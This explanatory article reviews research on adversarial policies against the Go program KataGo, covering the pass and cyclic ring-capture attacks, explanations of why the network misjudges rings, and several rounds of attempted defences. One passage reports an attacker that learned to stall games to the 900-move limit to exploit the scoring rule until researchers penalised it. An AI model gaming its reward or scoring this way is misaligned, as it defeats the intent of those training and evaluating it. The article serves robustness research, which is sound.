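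Later tests confirm that the mix of opponents used in retraining matters. Wu and colleagues retrained a runner only on games against their attacker. It then won more than 95% of games against the attacker but just 16% against a normal blocker. Guo and colleagues mixed in normal games, and their runner won 59% against a normal blocker, compared with 60% before retraining. In Bui and colleagues' tests, mixed retraining raised the victims' win rate against normal opponents from 71% to 87% in Kick and Defend but lowered it from 44% to 33% in Sumo Ants.

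The strength of the attacker used in retraining also matters. In StarCraft II, a victim retrained against Gleave and colleagues' type of attacker won or drew 87% of games against that type, but only 4% against Guo and colleagues' stronger attacker. A victim retrained against the stronger attacker won or drew 89% of games against it and 99% against the weaker one.

In these three later papers, the retrained victims faced attackers that had learned to beat the original victims. The victims' high win rates therefore correspond to the stage of Gleave and colleagues' experiment before the new attackers trained. In the tests with neutral bystanders, the attackers did retrain. A defence called PATROL, designed for two-player zero-sum games, kept a StarCraft victim's win rate at 82% under attack, but the rate fell to 38% after the attackers retrained and their number changed.

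## The attack on the Go program KataGo

The simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers were far clumsier than people, so their failures did not show whether the same kind of attack would work on a highly skilled agent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested this by training two attackers against KataGo, a free Go program that normally plays much better than any human. One made KataGo end games too early. The other won 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting, although a novice could beat this attacker.

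### Capturing, passing and scoring

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group, and removes it from the board, by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points. It is dead if it is still on the board but can't escape capture.

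A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores the points their stones occupy plus the empty areas they surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Programs can't negotiate, so they usually use Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands. An empty area belongs to a player only if it borders that player's stones and no others. Wang and colleagues used a version that removes dead stones first, but only where the surrounding group would survive even if its owner passed on every turn.

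### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, has a neural network with two main outputs. For any position, the policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can play without search, using the policy output alone. Normally it also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time.

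Each addition to the tree starts from the current position and follows moves downward. At a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the search takes the move leading to the position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c\mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions already examined from $c$ onward, $\pi(c\mid x)$ is the probability from the policy output, $S$ is the number of positions examined in a branch, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that is worst for KataGo. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for the positions that led there. The number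 of positions examined per move is called the number of visits, and KataGo usually plays the move whose branch received the most visits.

The search can correct the network's mistakes, but it also depends on the network. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the search has examined 101 positions, an untried move with probability 0.5 gets a bonus of 5, while one with probability 0.001 gets a bonus of 0.01. The search may therefore skip a good move if the network gives it a very low probability. And if the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the search may find the mistake only by following a line of play almost to the capture.

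KataGo learned by self-play. Training adjusted the policy output to imitate the moves its search chose and the value output to predict who won. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 visits or more. They estimated that with 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo points above the best human, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They got these figures by chaining together results between several programs, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

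### Why KataGo looked hard to exploit

Self-play ought to remove easy exploits, because a program that trains against itself tends to find any trick that beats its current version and then learn to counter it. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a player that nobody can exploit. Other researchers had argued that circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer in real games such as Go as players get stronger.

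People had also been using KataGo and fixing its flaws for years. One known weakness of Go programs was the ladder, a chase across the board in which each side has only one sensible move at a time, often for dozens of moves. David Wu added a separate routine that works out ladders and gives the network the result. Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo to study their games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaws their attackers later found.

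### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues built the attacker with KataGo's own design and training code, but gave it a much smaller network. They replaced self-play with what they call victim-play, in which the attacker plays every game against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

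The attack also needed a different tree search. Ordinary search predicts both players' moves with one network, which makes sense when a program plays itself. An attacker that did this would predict KataGo's moves with its own network and miss the mistakes it needs to find. The new search, adversarial MCTS, uses the attacker's network on the attacker's turns and KataGo's network on KataGo's turns, so the attack needs grey-box access to KataGo.

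In the sampling variant, the search draws each of KataGo's replies at random from KataGo's policy output. This predicts KataGo almost perfectly when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. The recursive variant runs a complete KataGo search for every reply, which makes the prediction as good as it can be but multiplies the computation. An attacker with 600 visits facing a KataGo with 4,096 would need up to about 2.5 million visits per move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the sampling variant and used the recursive one mainly to measure how much the attack gains from better predictions.

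Even a partial simulation of KataGo can help the attacker. In five games against KataGo with a million visits, the attacker reached a winning position but then made a mistake that gave up the win. The recursive search found the right move in three of these five positions when it simulated KataGo with 100 visits, and in all five when it used 100,000.

The attacker's network started from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have required white-box access and might have produced only a slightly stronger KataGo. But a random network loses nearly every game against a good player, so at first it learns very little from wins and losses. One of the two ways Wang and colleagues dealt with this was to use KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point of the board. An attacker can learn to make these predictions from games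 it loses.

They also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult opponents. KataGo's developers publish snapshots of the network from throughout its training. The attacker began against an early snapshot and moved to a later one when it won more than half its games. For the second attack, the curriculum continued after the strongest snapshot by giving KataGo 2 visits, then 4, then 8, up to 131,072, and the attacker had to win 75% of games at each of these levels before moving up. The curriculum makes rare combinations less of a problem because the attacker can find a winning plan against a weak opponent and then adapt it, instead of having to find one by chance that works against the strongest.

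### The pass attack

The first attacker trained only against KataGo without search, and it won 99.9% of games. It takes one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo, except for a few stones scattered inside KataGo's area. Human players would call those stones dead and KataGo the clear winner. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones still count, so the large empty area around them borders both colours and belongs to nobody, and the attacker's corner gives it the higher score.

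In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its value output always gave a win probability above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by about 86.

KataGo made a real mistake by passing under the rules it was playing, though one could object that it lost on a technicality. It has optional settings for human-style scoring, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off. The network receives the rules as an input, and the rules used in these games were the most common in its training. KataGo could also have won by playing on and capturing the scattered stones.

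Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a graphics processor for data centres, which is 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the attacker won 15% of games with the sampling search and 88% with the recursive search, but with 32 visits KataGo was immune to both. Against KataGo without search, even an untrained program that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of the games in which KataGo had the black stones.

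Wang and colleagues removed the flaw with a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory the opponent can never take. The pass attacker then lost every game, and KataGo's ordinary strength hardly changed.

The rule introduced a smaller weakness. In some standoffs, called seki, whichever player moves first loses their stones. The right choice is to pass, but the rule forbids it. An attacker that started training from an early KataGo snapshot learned to set up such standoffs, and it beat KataGo only when the rule was on. An attacker that started from random weights found a different flaw in the patched program, so a single training run may reveal only one of several weaknesses.

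### The cyclic attack

The second attacker exploits a different, far more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attacker uses 600 visits in every result in the table.

| KataGo's setting | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
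| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The win rate is about the same with and without the passing rule, so the attack doesn't depend on the patch. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Wang and colleagues could finish the games only by splitting KataGo's search into 1,024 parallel threads, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. With only 50 games at that setting, the true win rate could be between roughly 58% and 84%.

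Training the attacker took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, which is 14% of the estimated minimum of 15,881 GPU-days used to train KataGo. The attacker trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo did. Most of the attacker's training computation went into running KataGo's search in the later stages of the curriculum. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits and the passing rule.

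The attacker's result depends almost entirely on one capture. In the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, a page of the project's website, it won six games against KataGo playing with ten million visits, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

### One game from opening to capture

Kellin Pelrine, a team member and expert-level amateur (6 dan), explained a typical game in *Game analysis*, on the same website. KataGo played black, with 1,600 visits and the passing rule, against a slightly earlier version of the attacker.

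The attacker's opening moves were poor. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at more than 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the attacker began to build a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere the attacker stayed near the edge and let KataGo take the centre. Pelrine suspects this helped later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

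From move 74, the attacker used its "dead" stones to start an encirclement. KataGo's stones around them gradually formed a ring, and over more than 100 moves the attacker surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game continued for another 109 moves, and the attacker won by 83.5 points.

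None of the attacker's stones could have done this damage alone, because the small group is useless unless KataGo surrounds it, and the outer stones need that ring to capture. The attacker also gives away territory for most of the game, so an attacker that chose each move for its immediate effect on the score would never play this way, just as the one-step attacker in the worked example never diverted its victim to state B.

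The capture also has to be too many moves ahead for KataGo's search to find. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker beat KataGo without search by capturing large groups that KataGo could usually have saved one move earlier. This attack won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker then switched to capturing rings, but it did not win consistently against deep search until towards the end of training, when it began to make the capture certain several moves in advance.

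Pelrine measured this delay in 50 of the attacker's wins by counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the earliest possible capture. The delay averaged 6.4 moves against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves when the fully trained attacker played KataGo with ten million visits.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is usually above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. In a second game on the same page, the estimate swung back and forth before the capture. It was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The attacker captured the group on the next move.

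### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points of the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network probably passes a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then appear to have twelve or eighteen, and so seem safe.

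To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training did little to reinforce correct counting. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation is roughly right. His main evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the surrounded group stays surrounded.

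In similar comparisons, Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break a ring without changing which groups were safe or what the best move was, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. The clearest differences inside the network were in a few parts of the 26th layer. Convolution may not be the whole explanation, because according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, from the team's later work, a Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of network, is also vulnerable.

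Some people knew about the misjudgement before the attack. Wu, who posts as lightvector, recalled in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that people first noticed it in about 2020 or 2021, and that he found it in other Go programs at the time. But Wang and colleagues didn't know about it when they trained their attacker, and nobody had known that a player could reliably bring about such positions. The attacker learned how to do this from an empty board.

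Deeper search helps KataGo avoid some losing moves, but not all. Pelrine picked the last winnable position from each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. These positions come only from games that the attacker won, so they show that KataGo can miss the trap even with a billion visits, but they don't measure how often it would.

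### Adding stones to a finished position

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, attacked KataGo without playing against it. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that didn't change who should win. They counted the attack as successful if KataGo then chose a clearly losing move where it had previously chosen a good one.

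To check whether an added stone was harmless, they used a stronger examiner, KataGo with 800 visits. The examiner's estimated chance of winning could change by no more than 10 percentage points, and the added stones had to lie in territory that one player already controlled. This left an average of about 600,000 altered positions per game. Running the examiner took most of the computation, so they first ran the victim, which needed less, on each altered position. This let them discard more than 99% of the candidates without running the examiner again.

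The table shows the share of 19 games in which they found at least one position where KataGo chose a losing move.

| KataGo's visits | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The attack's success rate was already falling at 50 visits, well below the 128 at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman. Three amateur players reviewed a sample of the results and could quickly confirm in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. They recognised all the losing moves KataGo chose without search as mistakes, but only 70% of those it chose with search.

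Lan and colleagues found that the network often relies too heavily on the most recent move. When they averaged its policy output over two orderings of the last few moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack against KataGo without search fell from 84% to 58%.

This weakness also makes the attack less realistic. The network's input includes the recent moves as well as the board, so when the attacker adds a black and a white stone, KataGo appears to have just played one of them itself. Wang and colleagues objected that KataGo wouldn't have chosen such a move, and that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could just make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer a program into the positions they find. In "2STEP", their name for the two-stone version, the steps are the added stones. The attacker picks both stones for their effect on KataGo's next move, without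 the long preparation needed to capture a ring.

They also criticised the pass attack because KataGo would have won those games under the scoring people normally use. This criticism doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, since a captured group is lost under any version of the rules.

### Other programs and human imitators

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the attacker had trained only against KataGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than the new opponent's. But they are high for a weak player. In the comments on the forum post, Tony Wang calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the top 250 people.

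People applied the attacker's method to new programs better than the attacker did. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. The method is to place a small group where the program will surround it, surround the program's ring loosely, make the capture certain before the program defends, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

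The results are on another page of the website, *Human games*. Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and then the strongest program available on the online server KGS. In the remaining game, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Others have used the method against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

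People still use the method. According to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026), Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said that people can now beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", even when giving them nine handicap stones. Ke lost to AlphaGo in 2017 and believes he would have won if he had known the trick. That is plausible, because AlphaGo's successors share the weakness, but nobody has tested it on AlphaGo.

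### Attackers that lose to novices

The attacker took little compute to train, but it could still simply be a stronger player than KataGo, because a more efficient training method could in principle produce a stronger player with less compute. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a circle of results, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats the attacker.

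Tony Wang, a novice, played both attackers. He beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass attacker by more than 250 points each time. The team also let the public play the cyclic attacker on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. So the attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The human games were slightly unfair to the attacker, because its search predicted each opponent's moves as if the opponent were KataGo. But predicting a novice's moves perfectly probably wouldn't have helped much, since the attacker did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

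No single rating can describe these results. On the Elo scale, winning 97% of games means a lead of about 600 points. Wang and colleagues rate KataGo at about 4,500 with 512 visits, and more visits make it stronger. A consistent scale would therefore rate the attacker above 5,000, while the best human was rated 3,845. Extra search also didn't improve the attacker the way it improves ordinary Go programs. The attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more may have hurt its results.

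The win rate also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how far an opponent can push its win rate below that of a perfect player. Two perfect players who swapped colours after every game would each win half the time. KataGo with 4,096 visits won 2.7% of its games against the attacker, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. Timbers and colleagues independently trained a similar attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows.

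*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from Pelrine's wins that the strongest Go programs are no longer "superhuman", since strong human players can beat them. One commenter replied that the players were using a strategy that a computer had found with about a tenth of KataGo's training computation. The author answered that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins. Both points are reasonable, but they concern who deserves credit for the wins. Either way, "superhuman" accurately describes KataGo's results only against opponents who don't know about the rings.

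Against such play, KataGo is still extremely strong. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. But Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin planned to protect that early lead and won by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

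## Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program on positions from the cyclic attack, and later versions learned to beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the defended program to test whether it had learned to protect its rings in general or only to recognise the rings that the original attacker built. They also trained new attackers against two defences of their own. Every defended program lost to a new attacker, and in nearly every case the attacker won by capturing a ring.

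Such a flaw ought to be easy to fix in Go. KataGo is already far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and anyone who understands the cyclic attack can easily teach a novice to stop it. There is also no basic conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit, since a perfect player would do both.

### Three definitions of robustness

For the simulated walkers, researchers could measure robustness against sensor errors of a given size. Go has no such scale, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three definitions of robustness.

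A program is human-robust if it makes no losing mistakes that a person would have avoided. In a hypothetical test, an observer who knows how the game will go can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without knowing what comes next, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky habits, such as some beginners' rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but can also remove stones that an attacker needs later, and these beginners would lose that protection as they learned to play better.

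Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attacker. For a victim $\pi_v$ and a level $p$, it is

$$C_p(\pi_v)=\min_{\pi_\alpha}\big\{\text{cost of training }\pi_\alpha:\ \Pr(\pi_\alpha\text{ beats }\pi_v)\ge 1-p\big\}$$

where the attacker may use no more computation per move than the victim. At $p=0.5$, this can't exceed the cost of training the victim, because an equally good copy would win half the games. With white-box access it is zero, since the attacker can simply copy the weights. Any attacker that someone has trained gives only an upper limit on $C_p$, because a cheaper one may exist. A failed attack gives no limit at all.

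The third definition, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly the victim's results improve when it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared each victim's improvement against an attacker with its improvement against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat their own copies.

None of the defended programs was human-robust. Tseng and colleagues judged that an amateur could stop their attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captured the ring.

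### Training on hand-made positions

Wu tried to defend KataGo by changing the starting positions of some of its self-play games. At first, 0.08% of games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online then found other kinds of ring, and as Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played both sides from each position and learned from the result. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training.

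Early evidence showed that adversarial training had limits. Wang and colleagues trained their original attacker further against KataGo's network from May 2023, which had five months of adversarial training. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attacker then won 188 of 400 games. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than three times and almost five times as much adversarial training. Both networks play better than any human, even when limited to 64 visits.

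| KataGo network | New attacker | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training cost, as share of network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original attacker, trained further | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attacker | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023 | First new ring attacker | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring attacker | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |

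Tseng and colleagues also report that further training, with 8% of the computation used for the defence, raised an attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. They don't give the number of visits for this figure, but it must be below 4,096, because their best ring attacker won only 75% at that number.

The first new ring attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original attacker's shapes varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that Wu's training had stopped many versions of the attack from working and left only a narrow one. The defence therefore gave some protection.

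In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attacker and the gift attacker to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the large-ring attacker, named for its bigger, oblong rings. They started from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network, trained it for another 293 GPU-days, and stopped while it was still improving. This additional training took less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train its victim.

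The large-ring attacker also did better against the older December network than the attacker trained against it, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. The 27% had therefore understated how exploitable the network was. That second attacker had received almost four times as much additional training, but Tseng and colleagues think it had happened to find a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

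Kellin Pelrine, the expert who had imitated the original attacker, learned both new ring attacks from game records. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of the project's website, describes his games against the December network. The first attack took him more than 20 attempts to work against the program at 512 visits. In the game where it worked, the move that threatened the ring also threatened a valuable capture elsewhere, which may be why the program missed the greater danger. The large-ring attack worked on his third attempt, with the program using 4,096 visits.

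### The gift attack

The gift attacker uses the superko rule to exploit a flaw unrelated to rings. The rule prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

KataGo gives away two stones by adding a stone to one of its own, and the attacker captures both. Normally KataGo could take one stone back, but this would restore the position from before the gift, which the superko rule forbids. The attacker then has time to give a dead group the second empty point it needs to live. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, and KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even without the rule.

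Preparing the attack takes much longer than carrying it out. In a game on the same page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. At move 263, the attacker secured one empty point for a dead group, so the group would now come to life if KataGo offered stones there again. KataGo did so at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

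Extra search helps KataGo more against the gift attack than against a cyclic one, because the damage comes within a few moves of the gift. The gift attack is also difficult because KataGo must rate the gift highly enough to take it, but must not examine the following moves closely enough to see the danger. Pelrine succeeded when KataGo used one visit, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

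The gift attacker's training shows how the scoring rules can misdirect a search for flaws. Training games ended after 900 moves, and the software then scored the board as it stood. The attacker learned to drag games out to this limit with repeated captures. Tseng and colleagues worried that it might be preserving positions that it would lose if play continued. When they counted games that reached the limit as losses for the attacker, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. When they penalized these games more than any ordinary loss, the share fell to zero.

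The finished attacker was so specialised that it won no games against KataGo's undefended 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits. Yet Wu found that older networks also evaluated the attacker's positions incorrectly. The attacker had apparently not learned to bring about those positions against a different opponent. A tester who tries only attackers trained against other programs can therefore miss a weakness.

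### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that people have already found. Tseng and colleagues next tried to cover every possible attack by repeatedly training an attacker and then training KataGo against it, a method they call iterated adversarial training.

They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the victim first trained against the latest attacker, which stayed fixed. These games made up 18% of its training, and the rest were self-play games to preserve its ordinary skill. The victim then stayed fixed while the attacker trained against it. After the ninth defence, they trained one more attacker to test the final victim.

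Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training against. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. The defence made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the final victim in 66% of games, although both were still far stronger than any human.

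The final attacker from the series beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also give a win rate of 90% without stating the search setting, which must again be below 4,096 visits. Training the attacker took 26% as much compute as training the victim, but the victim's total includes the compute used to train attackers in earlier rounds. Without those attackers, the figure is about 33%.

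The attacker's style of play is stronger evidence of a flaw than its 59% win rate, which would not show one by itself because the undefended KataGo did better against the same victim. In one game described on *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the project's website, the attacker placed four stones in a small diamond by move 39 and let the victim surround them with a ring of stones, which was complete by move 80. The attacker slowly closed in from outside, made the capture certain at move 193 and took the ring at move 231.

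An outside attacker wouldn't have the intermediate attackers and victims from the series. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers without them.

| Attacker | Starting point | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Training cost, as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari attacker | Early version that did not yet capture rings | 81% | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling attacker | Original cyclic attacker | 91% | 5% | 9% |

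The atari attacker is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari and gets the victim to build a ring from bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. These joints are normally secure because the owner can connect through one point of the gap if the opponent plays on the other. Here, each connection also removes one of the ring's liberties. In one game, the attacker threatened a series of joints from move 217, the victim kept connecting them, and the attacker captured the ring at move 223. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the attacker's stones in atari.

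The stalling attacker passes on its first few turns. When it plays Black, this should lose immediately, because the victim could pass too and win on the points White gets for moving second. A KataGo setting prevents that reply. Turning the setting off defeats this attacker, although Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced a different attack.

Both attackers won less than 6% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training had stopped helping. The final attacker from the series won ten times as often at the same setting, so a tester who had only the other two could have wrongly concluded that nine rounds of defence plus a deep search made KataGo safe.

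### When the attacker is the weak part of the test

Some victims in the series looked robust because their attackers were poorly trained. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more, but the final attacker beat every victim, including these three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers got stuck in local optima, where small changes to an attack make it worse even though a very different attack would do better. Short training may also have contributed, since the attackers from rounds six and eight each received about 300 GPU-days, compared with 1,005 for the final one.

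In round four, the attacker first trained against an unfinished version of the victim. It then moved to the finished victim at 64 visits and won only 3% of games, and more preparation raised this to just 5%. Starting again against the finished victim at four visits worked much better, and the attacker eventually trained against it at 256 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that starting this way would have saved 420 GPU-days. If they had stopped before this change, the victim would have seemed much more robust than it was.

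The settings tested on the simulated walkers raised a similar problem, but researchers could train thousands of attackers there. In Go, a single attacker can take more than a thousand GPU-days. It is also hard to know when to stop training, because a flat training curve doesn't prove that further training is useless. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

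The starting point affects what kind of attack training produces. Of the 15 attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained, 14 captured rings, but 13 of the 15 started from attackers that already did, so the count is weak evidence that rings are KataGo's main weakness. The other two started from an early version that didn't capture rings. One found the gift attack and the other found the bamboo-joint ring. Two cases are too few to estimate how many other weaknesses exist, but they show that an earlier starting point can lead to a new attack.

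Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker starting from KataGo's own network, but it made no progress in 50 million training steps. Other attackers had clearly improved by that point.

Training a victim against a wide range of attacks is difficult because finding each new attack takes much more compute than defending against a known one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the victims. Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed to train attacks, so that a victim can learn from many more of them, or finding training methods that generalise better from a few.

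They also suggest updating the victim while attackers are learning to beat it, although an attacker could still win if it found new attacks faster than the developers could respond.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had blamed the flaw on KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program with a vision transformer instead. A vision transformer divides the board into small squares, here two points by two, and can compare any two of them in every layer. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the research, says they hoped this wider view would help with large rings.

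The transformer was trained entirely on its own self-play games, starting with 4 layers and growing to 8 and then 16. With 65,536 visits, it reached ninth place on the online server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third after misplaying a difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also handled badly.

The original cyclic attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against one using 512 visits, a high rate for an attacker that loses to amateurs. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting by capturing a ring of stones, and found this the easiest of the new attacks to carry out.

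The attacker's total training took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's, and the additional training alone took about 73% as much. The result is good evidence that transformers can misjudge rings, but it gives little indication of how much compute someone would need to exploit a transformer trained as long as KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings, and the transformer's attacker beat that too. Both networks became vulnerable to the original attacker early in training, and generally became more vulnerable as their ordinary play improved. This happened at a lower level of skill for the convolutional network, so the transformer may have been slightly more robust than a convolutional network of equal strength.

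### Why the rings remain a problem

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the flaw. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. In self-play, the opponent always has the same strength and chooses moves the same way, so the program has little incentive to explore unusual positions. It can learn a method of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

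Self-play could have created the flaw, but that doesn't fully explain why it survives. The defended programs were trained on many rings, and in the nine-round experiment 18% of the victim's games were against attackers that built them. The programs learned to handle those rings but still misjudged others that a person would consider only slightly different. So the networks also generalised poorly from the examples they got.

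Nobody can separate these causes using only programs that learned through self-play. A better test would compare such programs with an equally strong one trained another way. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. They did not try either in Go.

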